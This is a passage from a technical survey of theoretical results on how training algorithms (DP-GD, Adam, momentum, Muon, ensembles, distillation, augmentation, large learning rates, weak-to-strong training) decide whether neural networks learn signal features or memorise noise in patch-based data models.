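Differential privacy limits how much a trained network can reveal about any one training example. An algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private if changing one example raises the probability of any outcome from $p$ to at most $e^\varepsilon p + \delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Differentially private gradient descent (DP-GD) achieves this by adding fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_b$ to the gradient at every step. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* proves that adding this noise can improve accuracy, although people usually expect it to reduce accuracy.

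The activation $\phi$ in the proof is $z^q/(q\kappa^{q-1})$ for responses $z$ between 0 and a small threshold $\kappa$, with $q\ge3$, and linear with slope 1 above $\kappa$. The added noise doesn't change the form of the updates for $\gamma$ and $\rho_i$, but it moves the filters, which changes their responses and therefore $\phi'$. After $t$ steps, it has shifted a filter's response to $\mu$ by a random amount of typical size $\eta\sigma_b\sqrt t\,\lVert\mu\rVert$. Once this size exceeds $\kappa$, some filter of each class responds to the signal with slope 1, and the growth of its signal coefficient no longer depends on a tiny starting response.

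The noise vectors of the training examples benefit in the same way, so DP-GD does not stop memorisation, but it changes the ratio of the growth rates. With a power activation, $\tfrac n2\mathrm{SNR}^q$ determines whether signal or noise is learned first. When every slope is 1, the signal coefficient of an active filter grows about $\tfrac n2\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times as fast as a noise coefficient. For $n=1000$, $q=3$ and an SNR of 0.05, $\tfrac n2\mathrm{SNR}^3$ is 0.06 but $\tfrac n2\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 1.25. This explains why the paper proves an advantage for SNRs from about $n^{-1/2}$ to about $n^{-1/q}$, or 0.03 to 0.1 in this example.

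In that range, the paper's lower bounds given earlier on the test loss and test error of plain gradient descent apply. DP-GD has a test error of at most 1% if it stops after on the order of $m/(\eta\lVert\mu\rVert^2)$ steps. Early stopping is part of the result because the effect of the added noise and the loss of privacy both increase with every step.

The privacy guarantee is much weaker at realistic sizes. For an SNR below 1, the theorem gives $\varepsilon$ as a constant times $\frac{m^3}{n^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^4}\log\frac2\delta$. With ten filters per class, 1,000 examples, an SNR of 0.1 and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this is about 120 before multiplying by the unspecified constant, which is almost no protection. The comparison with plain gradient descent also requires a very high dimension. The theorem for DP-GD needs $\kappa$ below about $\mathrm{SNR}/m$, and the theorem for plain gradient descent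 needs $d$ above about $m^6n^4/\kappa^4$ when $q=3$. For $m=10$, $n=1000$ and an SNR of 0.05, $d$ must therefore be above $10^{27}$.

The paper's simulations use much smaller networks and data, with $d=2000$, 1,000 examples, 100 filters per class and $\lVert\mu\rVert=1$. Approximate test accuracies were:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | SNR | Gradient descent | DP-GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 100% | 100% |
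| 0.3 | 0.07 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 75% | 95% |

### When privacy noise hurts

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, studied gradient descent with added noise on the same two-patch data and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their activation is $\max(0,z)^q$ with $q>2$ and has no linear part. They prove that the network learns the signal if both $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ and $n\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$ are at least of constant order, up to logarithms. The second condition is needed for their privacy guarantee. They also assume that $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/\sqrt n$, in which case the second condition follows from the first, apart from constants and logarithms. Privacy therefore adds little to the proved requirements in the range they consider.

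Their second result contradicts the other paper more directly. Where plain gradient descent memorises noise, private training does too, with a test loss of at least 0.1, as long as $\varepsilon$ is not very small. This covers the SNRs between $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1/q}$, where that paper proves that DP-GD succeeds.

Both results can be correct because the added noise has different effects. In the analysis of Ding and colleagues, the noise accumulated over training is no larger than the initial weights. It acts like a slightly different random start, and the initial scale cancels out when comparing how fast the network learns the signal and the noise in the data. In the other paper, DP-GD helps because the accumulated noise pushes responses past $\kappa$ into the linear part of the activation. The activation Ding and colleagues use has no linear part. The papers also bound different quantities,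 one the test loss and the other the test error.

In a simulation by Ding and colleagues with an SNR of 0.6, private training closely matched ordinary training at $\varepsilon=5$ and $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the memorised noise was no longer smaller than the learned signal. Raising the SNR to 3 restored signal learning.

Private training can also hurt by preventing useful memorisation. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the noise patches vary in different directions for different classes. Memorised noise then carries information about the class and helps with unusual examples whose noise patches match it strongly. Their algorithm clips gradients by shortening any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which weakens the updates that memorise noise. The noise added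 for privacy also disturbs what the filters have memorised.

Their bounds on the test error increase with the added noise, and faster for unusual examples than for typical ones. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that private training does worse. The experiments are stronger evidence that it does. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, private training with $\varepsilon=8$ was much less accurate on the images that contribute most to the variation within a class than on the others, while non-private training was almost equally accurate on both groups. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* cites this work as showing that private training can help with unusual examples, but the results of this work suggest the opposite.

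### Adam, momentum and Muon

The algorithms so far modify the loss, the labels or the gradient and then take an ordinary gradient step. Adam with a small learning rate instead moves every weight by roughly $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Zou and colleagues proved in 2021 that this update can make Adam fail where gradient descent succeeds. In their data model, the signal lies along a single input coordinate. The noise is the sparse kind described earlier, in which each training example has $s$ nonzero noise coordinates that no other example shares.

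Adam removes the factor $1/n$ that slows memorisation in gradient descent, because it moves a weight by $\eta$ however small the gradient is. The response to the signal grows by at most about $\eta$ per step. The response to a noise patch grows by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of the patch's entries, a product of order $\eta s\sigma$. In this data model, the noise response therefore grows about $\sqrt s$ times faster, up to logarithmic factors, even though the noise patch has no larger norm than the signal. Adam with the full training set memorises the noise, and weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, does not fix this.

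In practice, people run Adam on small random batches. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* shows that using small batches reverses the result. The theorems use nearly the same data and the activation $\max(0,z)^q$ with $q\ge3$. When the batch size $B$ is a constant fraction of $n$, the training error is zero but the test error is close to one half. When $n/B$ is large enough, the test error tends to zero.

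In mini-batch Adam with weight decay, a noise coordinate has a data gradient only when its example is in the batch, which happens once every $n/B$ steps. In the other steps, its only gradient comes from weight decay. Adam rescales even a tiny gradient to a full-size step, so these steps quickly undo the memorisation. The signal appears in every example, so the weight on it grows at every step.

The paper also explains why Adam tolerates less weight decay than AdamW, a variant that applies the decay outside the rescaling. In Adam, a decay coefficient much larger than $\sigma_0^{q-2}$ dominates the rescaled step and keeps the weights near their initial values. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 16, Adam's error rose sharply for coefficients above 0.05, while AdamW worked up to 0.5. The test error of both rose sharply above a critical batch size. The paper notes that some modern vision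 networks train well with large batches, which the theorems do not predict. A signal along one coordinate is the least favourable case for Adam. If the same signal were spread evenly over all $d$ coordinates, steps of equal size in each would raise the response $\sqrt d$ times faster.

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. Jelassi and Li (2022) studied it in *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning*, using data where every example contains the same signal direction but a small fraction contain it only weakly. These weak examples have SNRs of about $d^{-0.24}$, and there are too few of them to teach the signal alone. With the activation $z^3$, gradient descent first learns the signal from the strong examples. Once it fits them, their $g_i$ are close to zero, and the remaining gradient comes from the weak examples,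 whose noise is larger than their signal. The network memorises that noise and fails on new weak examples, though it classifies new strong ones correctly.

With momentum, the running average still contains the large early gradients along the signal. The signal coefficient therefore keeps growing after the strong examples have stopped contributing, until the filters respond to the weak signal too. Jelassi and Li imitated weak examples on CIFAR-10 by shuffling the colour channels of 10% of the images. Momentum raised a VGG-19 network's overall accuracy from 68.3% to 79.5%, and its accuracy on the altered images from 34.8% to 53.3%.

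Momentum's advantage depends on the data. It brought no consistent gain on Gaussian inputs labelled by another network, and in one case accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.6%. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the gain disappeared for very small batches, and data augmentation and batch normalisation removed most of it for larger batches.

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and takes steps of equal size in all the main directions of its gradient. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained with Muon handled corrupted images and text better than networks trained with Adam or SGD. They also proved that, for a one-layer classifier on data with one component shared between classes and another specific to each class, Muon reaches a larger margin than Adam or gradient descent at the same training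 loss.

No theorem seems to exist yet for Muon on the two-patch data. When the signal is strong, Muon's equal steps in all directions would remove the advantage the signal gets from being shared across examples, but they might help a signal whose gradient is weaker than the noise's. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the data, with neither Muon nor gradient descent always better. Its images contained a handwritten digit and a separate pixel pattern, and both the optimiser and the data affected which of the two the network relied on.

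### How much depends on the chosen setting

The results come from different activations and SNRs, as the following table shows. Conditions omit constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Effect on the signal | Effect on the noise | Regime of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example gradient penalty (Meng and colleagues) | Growth almost unchanged | Growth reversed while the penalty is on | $\max(0,z)^2$; signal much shorter than noise |
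| Random label flips (Huang and colleagues) | Continues to grow | Stalls at a constant level | $\max(0,z)^2$; SNR below $n^{-1/2}$ |
| DP-GD (*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*) | Passes $\kappa$, then grows steadily | Also passes $\kappa$ | Power $q\ge3$, then linear; SNR from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-1/q}$ |
| Noisy gradient descent (Ding and colleagues) | Needs $n\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{SNR}\ge1$ as well as $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q\ge1$ | Memorised if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q\le1$ and $\varepsilon\ge\mathrm{SNR}$ | $\max(0,z)^q$, $q>2$ |
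| Large-batch Adam (*Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*) | Grows by at most about $\eta$ per step | Grows about $\sqrt s$ times faster | $\max(0,z)^q$, $q\ge3$; sparse noise; signal at least as long as noise |
| Small-batch Adam (same paper) | Grows at every step | Weight decay removes it between visits | The same |
| Momentum (Jelassi and Li) | Continues to grow after the strong examples are fitted | No longer needed to fit the weak examples | $z^3$; a few weak examples among strong ones |

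No two of the successful algorithms have theorems for the same activation and the same SNRs, so the table cannot be used to rank them. One objection is that each paper picks the setting in which its method wins. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* does this openly, since its stated aim is to show that privacy noise improves accuracy on at least one task.

The linear rule from the previous section, which sums the training patches multiplied by their labels, helps measure how much the choice of training algorithm matters. Its response to the signal in a new example is $\mathrm{SNR}^2\sqrt{nd}$ times the standard deviation of its response to the noise in that example.

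In the hardest DP-GD simulation, this ratio is 2.8 and the rule errs on about 0.2% of new examples, while DP-GD erred on about 5% and plain gradient descent on 25%. In the single run of Huang and colleagues described above, the ratio is 5.1 and the rule errs on less than one example in a million. Plain gradient descent did badly in both simulations because the power activation favours whichever patch the filters already match. By the earlier calculation for ReLU, a ReLU network should also do well there without label flips or privacy noise. Label flips and privacy noise therefore partly correct a weakness of the power activation.

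The same objection is weaker for the gradient penalty. In the simulations of Meng and colleagues, the linear rule would misclassify about 19% of new examples at a noise level of 0.5 and 46% at 1.5, while their network approached perfect accuracy at both. The linear rule would also be close to guessing at the very low SNRs covered by the theorem of Huang and colleagues, so the advantage proved there does not come from the activation alone. The simulations used SNRs of 0.03 and above, so they do not test that range.

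## Data with several features per class

In the two-patch model, each class has one signal, and a network either learns it or memorises noise. Most real classes have several recognisable features, and a single image may lack some of them. A car photographed from the front, for example, may not show its wheels. Several papers therefore give each class more than one signal vector, or feature, and study which features a network learns. A network that has missed a feature may misclassify a new example that contains only that feature.

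### Why one network learns only some features

Allen-Zhu and Li give an example with two classes and four orthogonal features, $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the first class and $v_3$ and $v_4$ for the second. In the first class, 80% of the examples contain both $v_1$ and $v_2$, 10% contain only $v_1$, and 10% contain only $v_2$. The second class follows the same pattern. Every example also contains one feature of the other class, with a weight of 0.1. Examples with both features of their own class are called multi-view, and the others are called single-view.

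A network trained on the labels learns one feature of each class. Each feature has its own patches, so the responses to $v_1$ and $v_2$ grow separately and accelerate, like signal and noise in the two-patch model. Suppose the activation is a fourth power for small responses, and the best starting response to $v_1$ is 20% larger than to $v_2$. By the earlier formula, $v_2$ then takes 1.44 times as long to take off, and the response to $v_2$ has grown only 1.8-fold when $v_1$ takes off. The network now classifies 90% of the class correctly, and these examples hardly affect later updates. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn $v_2$ from them, so it memorises their noise. Allen-Zhu and Li give the result as 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy.

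Whether the network learns the signal or the noise depends on their relative strengths. Here the features of a class are about equally strong, so the random initial weights determine which one the network learns. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the network can fail to learn a feature even if it is consistently somewhat stronger in the data than the others.

The formal model has $c$ classes with two features each and $c^2$ patches per example. Each feature fills a few patches. The faint traces of other features have weights of up to $c^{-1.5}$ in each patch, so they can add up to $\sqrt c$ over all patches, far more than the class's own features contribute. A linear classifier therefore fails, but an activation that shrinks small responses suppresses the traces.

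Let $s$ be the share of single-view examples. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for a large number of classes $c$, a single two-layer convolutional network reaches zero training error and a test error between $0.49s$ and $0.51s$. It misclassifies about half of the single-view examples because it misses about half of the features. The theorem applies to far more classes than is realistic. In the main text, the "missing" feature in a single-view example still has a weight of about $c^{-0.01}$, which is 0.93 for 1,000 classes and falls to 0.1 only at $10^{100}$ classes. The general version of the theorem allows other values.

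### Ensembles and distillation

If each of ten separately trained networks learns a given feature with probability one half, all ten miss it with probability about 0.1%. Their ensemble therefore responds to nearly every feature, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that its test error is at most $0.001s$.

Knowledge distillation trains one new network to match the outputs of the ensemble on the same training examples. These outputs contain information that the labels lack. If an example of the first class contains $v_1$, $v_2$ and a trace of $v_3$, the ensemble gives the two classes scores in the ratio 2 to 0.1, while a network that has learned $v_4$ but not $v_3$ gives the second class a score of zero. To match the 0.1, the new network has to learn $v_3$. The distilled network also has a test error of at most $0.001s$, although it is no larger than the individual networks.

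In self-distillation, a network continues training to match a single teacher network with the same architecture and different initial weights. Each has learned about half of the features, so together they cover about three quarters, and the theorem gives an error of at most $0.26s$.

The following accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent, compare a trained network with a tangent kernel.

| Method | ResNet-28-2 | Tangent kernel of ResNet-10-4 |
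|---|---|---|
| One model | 76.4 | 31.9 (best of ten) |
| Average of ten | 81.1 | 38.3 |
| Sum of ten, trained together | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| One model distilled from the ten | 79.0 | 31.4 |
| One self-distilled model | 78.1 | 27.6 |

Averaging helps kernel models because ten models have more random features than one, and training them together uses those features even better. A single kernel model cannot match the ensemble because it lacks the features of the other nine. A trained network, however, can learn the features it missed if the targets require them. When Allen-Zhu and Li averaged ten distilled ResNet-28-2 networks, they got 80.4% accuracy, no better than the original ensemble. This is expected if distillation had already passed on most of the features.

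Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether real images have redundant features by training networks on one eighth of the channels (feature maps) from an intermediate layer of a fixed network. In one ResNet-28-2 experiment, single-model accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. On Gaussian inputs labelled by another network, ensembles gave almost no improvement, even when 10% of the labels were wrong. This is evidence that the benefit of ensembles depends on the data and doesn't come simply from averaging out random variation.

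### Augmentation makes rare features common

Features can also differ in how often they occur. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which most cows face right. A network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the few that face left.

In their model, there are $K$ orthogonal features of length 1. Each example contains $yv_k$ in one patch, where $k$ is random and feature $k$ has frequency $p_k$. Another patch contains strong Gaussian noise, and the others may contain weak features with the wrong sign. The race from the two-patch model now takes place separately for each feature. Only the $np_k$ examples with feature $k$ push the filters along $v_k$, so the condition for learning it before the noise becomes, up to constants,

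$$n\,p_k\,\mathrm{SNR}^q\gg1.$$

For features below this cutoff, the network memorises the noise of the examples that contain them.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 facing right and 50 facing left, with an SNR of 0.2 and $q=3$. The left-hand side is 7.6 for the right-facing cows and 0.4 for the others, so the network memorises the left-facing ones. If we add a mirror image of every photograph, each direction occurs 1,000 times and both values become 8. Shen and colleagues add $K-1$ transformed copies of each example, exchanging the features so that all become equally common. The copies of a noise vector are nearly orthogonal to the original, so the network must memorise each one separately.

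They prove that, without augmentation, the network has learned only the most common feature when it fits all the training examples. With augmentation, it learns all the features and its test error is close to zero. Both results concern the first moment at which the network fits every training example by a constant margin, so they do not rule out that it would learn the rare features with longer training. The augmentation is also idealised, because it turns each feature exactly into another.

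The need for augmentation depends heavily on the activation. The linear rule that sums the training patches, each multiplied by its label, learns every feature with $p_k\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\sqrt{nd}\gg1$. In the cow example with $d=10^6$, its cutoff is a frequency of about 0.08%, compared with 12.5% for the network, so it would learn the left-facing cows without mirror images. However, it fails if the wrong-signed features in the background patches add up to more than the true feature, whereas the network's activation suppresses them.

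Augmentation can also weaken a misleading feature. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images, Shen and colleagues randomly shifted such a feature by up to two pixels in every pass through the data, leaving all other pixels unchanged. This made the feature harder to learn and improved test performance.

### How large steps can teach a weak feature

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, study data in which every example contains a weak feature $v$ and most also contain a strong feature $u$, each in its own patch. A network can fit most examples through $u$ alone, but its predictions are then no better than chance on new examples that contain only $v$. The paper uses the term "benign oscillation" for cases where large steps keep the network's output swinging around its target and this helps the network learn $v$.

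The activation is $\max(0,z)^2$ and the loss is half the squared difference between output and label. One step on an example with both features multiplies the responses to $u$ and $v$ by

$$1+A\,(1-yf)\quad\text{and}\quad 1+A\,\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2}(1-yf),\qquad A=\frac{2\eta\lVert u\rVert^2}{m}.$$

With a small learning rate, $yf$ rises smoothly to 1 as the network learns the strong feature. The network's responses to both features then stop changing, and by then its response to the weak feature has hardly grown.

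With $A=1.2$, the output never settles. While the strong feature dominates, $yf$ alternates between about 0.53 and 1.30, and the strong response is multiplied by 1.56 and then by 0.64, which returns it to its starting value. The errors $1-yf$ are 0.47 and −0.30, so their sum is positive. The output undershoots when the response is small, so restoring the response takes a larger error than reducing it. The positive sum makes the weak feature's response grow. If the weak feature is a fifth as long as the strong one, its response grows by about 0.8% every two steps, or tenfold in about 600 steps.

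Lu and colleagues prove that the weak feature's contribution to the output reaches at least $\delta/4$ for at least one class, where $\delta$ is the smallest distance between the output and the label on examples with the strong feature. They assume that this distance stays above 0.2 at every step and do not derive the oscillation from the learning rate. The theorem's learning rates correspond to $A$ between 0.5 and 0.8. By the update above, oscillations of the strong response die out when $A<1$, so these learning rates seem incompatible with the assumption that the distance stays above 0.2.

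The simulation used $A=1.2$, for which the oscillation persists, and 16 training examples, two of them without the strong feature. Over five runs, test accuracy was 99.38% with the large learning rate and 93.75% with a small one. The second figure is the accuracy expected from guessing on the one eighth of test examples that contained only the weak feature and classifying the rest correctly. The oscillation resembles momentum in Jelassi and Li's analysis, since both keep pushing the filters along a feature after the strong examples would otherwise have stopped contributing.

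### When a student surpasses its teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a student model trained on labels from a weaker teacher predicts better than the teacher. Researchers proved in 2025 that this can happen on patch data, with a linear convolutional teacher and a two-layer ReLU convolutional student.

Each class has an easy feature that always has the same sign and a hard feature that appears as $+\nu$ or $-\nu$ equally often. A linear filter that responds positively to $\nu$ responds negatively to $-\nu$, so a linear teacher cannot use the hard feature. A ReLU network can use one filter for $\nu$ and another for $-\nu$.

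In a small example without noise, the easy features of classes +1 and −1 are $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, and the hard ones are $\pm(0,0,1,0)$ and $\pm(0,0,0,1)$. The teacher's filter is $(1,-1,0,0)$. Of 400 examples, 40% have only the easy feature, 30% have both and 30% have only the hard one. The teacher's output is zero on the last group, so it can't classify those examples better than chance.

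| Examples | Number | Teacher correct | Student correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature only | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Both features | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Hard feature only | 120 | about 60 | 120 |
| Total | 400 | about 340 (85%) | 400 (100%) |

The student never receives the true labels. It learns the hard feature from the 120 examples with both features, which the teacher labels correctly because of the easy one. For example, $(0,0,1,0)$ occurs in 30 of these examples and in 30 with only the hard feature. The teacher labels about 15 of the second group wrongly, so the student sees $(0,0,1,0)$ with about 45 correct labels and 15 wrong ones.

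With noise, the result depends on the number $n$ of examples that the teacher labels. When there are few, noise memorisation dominates the student's training, and the losses of all examples stay roughly balanced, as in the analysis of Kou and colleagues. Let $p_e$, $p_b$ and $p_h$ be the shares of examples with the easy feature, both, and the hard feature, and let $\mu$ be an easy feature. If $np_b^2\lVert\nu\rVert^4/(\sigma^4d)$ is above a constant, the student's test error is at most

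$$(p_e+p_b)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n(2p_e+p_b)^2\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{C\sigma^4d}\Big)+p_h\exp\!\Big(-\frac{np_b^2\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{C\sigma^4d}\Big).$$

Among examples with only the hard feature, the correctly and wrongly labelled ones cancel out, so only a share $p_b$ of all examples contributes to learning that feature. The network's response to it is therefore proportional to $p_b$. As in the theorem of Kou and colleagues, the exponent contains the square of this response, so it has the factor $p_b^2$.

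Below a similar threshold, the student's error is at least $0.12p_h$, so the student does not fully learn the hard feature. The teacher's error is about $0.5p_h$, so this bound still allows the student to do better than the teacher.

With many examples, the student learns both features before it memorises noise. If training stops early, the student predicts the true label even for the training examples the teacher mislabelled. Training for longer can undo this. In the small example, suppose the student's output favours the true label by 3. Each correct label then has a weight $g_i$ of about 0.05, and each wrong one about 0.95. The 45 correct labels have a total weight of about 2 and the 15 wrong ones about 14, so the student starts to unlearn the hard feature. This late decline appeared in simulations, but the researchers did not prove it.

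The simulation used the same shares of examples as the table, with $d=2000$, $\sigma=0.1$, $\lVert\mu\rVert=0.4$ and $\lVert\nu\rVert=0.35$. The teacher reached 85.1%. With 75 examples the student stayed close to the teacher, with 2,000 it did better, and with 20,000 it became almost perfect before declining. The quantity $np_b^2\lVert\nu\rVert^4/(\sigma^4d)$ is 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000, which fits the predicted transition. Strictly, the theorem does not cover the case with 2,000 examples, because the easy feature is already too strong relative to the noise for memorisation to dominate.

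The effect was smaller on altered MNIST images, which showed pairs of digits, some dimmed to 2% of their brightness, surrounded by noise. The teacher was a small fully connected network and the student had three convolutional layers. The student did worse than the teacher with 500 examples (84.6% against 86.1%), better with 1,000 (88.3% against 85.9%), and only slightly better with 2,500 (86.6% against 85.9%). Results varied between runs by one to four percentage points, so the rise and fall of the student's advantage is only weak evidence for the theory.

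### Which results need separate patches

The ensemble result depends on features occupying separate patches. If both features of a class were added into one vector, $x=v_1+v_2+\xi$, every multi-view example that activated a filter would push that filter equally along $v_1$ and $v_2$. A single network would then learn both features, so an ensemble would add little.

Benign oscillation also relies on the strong and weak features being in separate patches. If they shared a patch, a filter would learn the weak feature in a fixed proportion to the strong one, even with small steps, but that proportion could be tiny. If the weak feature were a fifth as long as the strong one, the filter's response to it would grow only 4% as much.

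Augmentation helps whenever features differ in frequency and noise competes with the rare ones. Shen and colleagues also derive a cutoff for the linear rule, which gives the same response whether signal and noise occupy one patch or two. Separate patches and a power activation raise the cutoff, so augmentation helps with more features.

A student can also surpass its teacher without patches:

- Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study the effect for classification in a simplified model with more parameters than examples.
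- *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves it for ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. The student can make up for a penalty that was too weak in the teacher's training.
- Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's in networks with fixed random features. An error of 0.1 would become about 0.01, ignoring constants, and no larger power is possible in such networks if the teacher is optimally trained.

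These models do not describe how a student learns a feature that its teacher cannot represent. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) comes closer, since its student's features change during training, but that student has already partly learned the relevant feature in pretraining. In the patch model, the student starts from random weights and learns the hard feature from examples that also contain the easy one. The counting argument in the small example only requires the two features to occur together, so it would also apply to other data in which a learner can detect them separately.

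## Testing the assumptions: noise, dimension and separability

The two-patch theorems make simplifying assumptions that photographs do not satisfy. They assume that the noise is independent of the class, that each patch has far more dimensions than there are training examples, that a single direction separates the classes, and that the signal fills one patch. They also assume a two-layer network with fixed output weights. Several papers remove one of these assumptions and keep most of the others, so we can see how much each one matters.

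### Noise that depends on the class

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that large networks rarely show the harmful overfitting that the theorems predict for noisy data. They also cite 2020 experiments by Feldman and Zhang suggesting that a network has to memorise unusual training examples to reach near-optimal accuracy. In the two-patch model, however, memorising noise can never help on new data, because the noise in one example is unrelated to the label of another.

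The first part of the objection is somewhat too strong. The fully connected network of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted all its CIFAR-10 training images but misclassified 48% of new ones, which is harmful overfitting by the usual definition. The second part is harder to answer within the model, so Xu and Chen change the data.

Their version has several classes, each with its own signal vector $\mu_k$. The noise patch of an example of class $k$ is $\xi=A_k\zeta$, where $\zeta$ contains $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix $A_k$ determines the directions in which the noise of that class varies most. For example, the backgrounds of cow photographs might vary mainly in the type of grass, and the backgrounds of cat photographs in the type of furniture. If $A_k$ is the same for every class, the noise is again unrelated to the label.

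A short calculation shows how memorised noise becomes useful. Suppose that the filters of each class hold the noise vectors of its training examples, $n_k$ of them for class $k$. Take a new example of class $k$ with noise $\xi$. Its inner product with one memorised vector of class $j$ has mean zero and variance $\lVert A_k^\top A_j\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the matrix $A_k^\top A_j$. The total response to the memorised noise of class $k$ therefore has variance $n_k\lVert A_k^\top A_k\rVert_F^2$, and the response to that of class $j$ has variance $n_j\lVert A_k^\top A_j\rVert_F^2$. Xu and Chen call the ratio of these two quantities the noise correlation ratio:

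$$\Gamma_{k,j}=\frac{n_k\,\lVert A_k^\top A_k\rVert_F^2}{n_j\,\lVert A_k^\top A_j\rVert_F^2}.$$

When $\Gamma_{k,j}$ is large, the filters of the new noise patch's own class respond to it more strongly than those of class $j$. The sign of the response is random, because $\xi$ and $-\xi$ are equally likely, so a linear classifier could not use this difference in strength. The filters of a ReLU network memorise different subsets of the examples, so some respond positively whatever the sign of $\xi$. The output for each class adds up only the positive responses, which lets the network use the difference.

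The class-specific directions have to be strong for this to work. Suppose there are two equally large classes, and the noise of each has standard deviation 3 along a direction of its own and 1 in all others. With 10 directions in total, $\Gamma$ is 3.5. With 1,000 directions it is 1.06, because the directions that the classes share account for most of both variances.

Theorem 1 of Xu and Chen states that gradient descent brings the training loss below any target. The test error for class $k$ then depends on two ratios, with unspecified constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$:

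- **Strong signal.** If $n_k^2\lVert\mu_k\rVert^4$ exceeds $n_j\lVert A_k^\top A_j\rVert_F^2$ by a constant factor for every other class $j$, the error is at most
$$\sum_{j\ne k}\exp\!\Big(-c_1\frac{n_k^2\lVert\mu_k\rVert^4}{n_j\lVert A_k^\top A_j\rVert_F^2}\Big).$$
- **Correlated noise.** If $\Gamma_{k,j}$ exceeds a constant for every other class $j$, the error on atypical examples is at most $\sum_{j\ne k}\exp(-c_2L^2\Gamma_{k,j})$.
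- **Neither.** If both ratios are small, the error is at least $c_3$.

For noise of equal strength in all directions, $\lVert A_k^\top A_j\rVert_F^2$ is about $\sigma^4d$, and the first bound has the same form as that of Kou and colleagues. The second bound is new. An example counts as atypical if the filters of its own class that it activates have a response to its noise of at least about $L$ standard deviations. This definition depends on the trained network and selects test examples to which the correct filters already respond strongly. The theorem adds that the filters of the other classes respond less.

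The size $n_j$ of the other class appears in the denominator of $\Gamma_{k,j}$. If $\Gamma_{k,j}$ is 5 for classes of equal size, it falls to 0.5 when class $j$ has ten times as many examples. Xu and Chen use this to explain an earlier observation by Sagawa and colleagues that discarding examples from a large group can reduce the error on a small one. The theorem only shows that an upper bound on the error increases, but the variance calculation supports the same explanation.

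Xu and Chen tested the theorem on synthetic data with five classes, $d=1000$ and 100 training examples per class, using 100 filters. They varied the length of the signals from 0.001 to 3.8 and $\Gamma$ from 1 to 1,400. Test accuracy rose with both, and at high $\Gamma$ it was close to optimal even when the signal length was almost zero. In a second experiment they varied the class size from 10 to 200 examples. Accuracy improved with more examples when the network had to rely on the signal, but stayed about the same when it had to rely on the noise. This agrees with the formulas, since class sizes cancel in $\Gamma$ when all classes are equally large.

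In this simulation, Xu and Chen gave each class's noise a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction except one, and adjusted the remaining one to set $\Gamma$. If the remaining directions for different classes are orthogonal, $\Gamma = 1{,}400$ requires a standard deviation of about 28 in that direction, which then accounts for three quarters of the squared length of a typical noise patch. Such a patch in effect contains a second signal with a random sign, like the hard feature in the weak-to-strong example. The high accuracy therefore shows that a ReLU network can learn a signal of this kind, but is weaker evidence about ordinary noise.

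For real images, Xu and Chen scored each training example by how much removing it would reduce the squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\hat\Sigma\rVert_F^2$ of the estimated covariance matrix of its class. The score can be computed without training a network. Scrawled digits and hard-to-recognise objects had high scores. Xu and Chen then removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring fraction of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, and ResNet-18 on the rest. Removing high-scoring images reduced test accuracy much more than removing low-scoring ones.

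This supports the claim that atypical examples are valuable, but other explanations fit equally well. The score uses whole images, so it also measures variation in the objects themselves. A rare view of a car would score highly. Removing it would hurt a network that needs to see each feature often enough, as in the model of Shen and colleagues, even if the network had memorised no noise.

Xu and Chen keep most of the other simplifications. Their noise is orthogonal to every signal vector, each example has one signal patch and one noise patch, all training labels are correct, and the output weights are fixed. The theorem also requires the noise to be spread over at least about $n^2$ directions and each class to have at least about ten times as many filters as there are training examples. The simulation, with 500 examples, satisfies neither condition.

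### Dimension far above the number of examples

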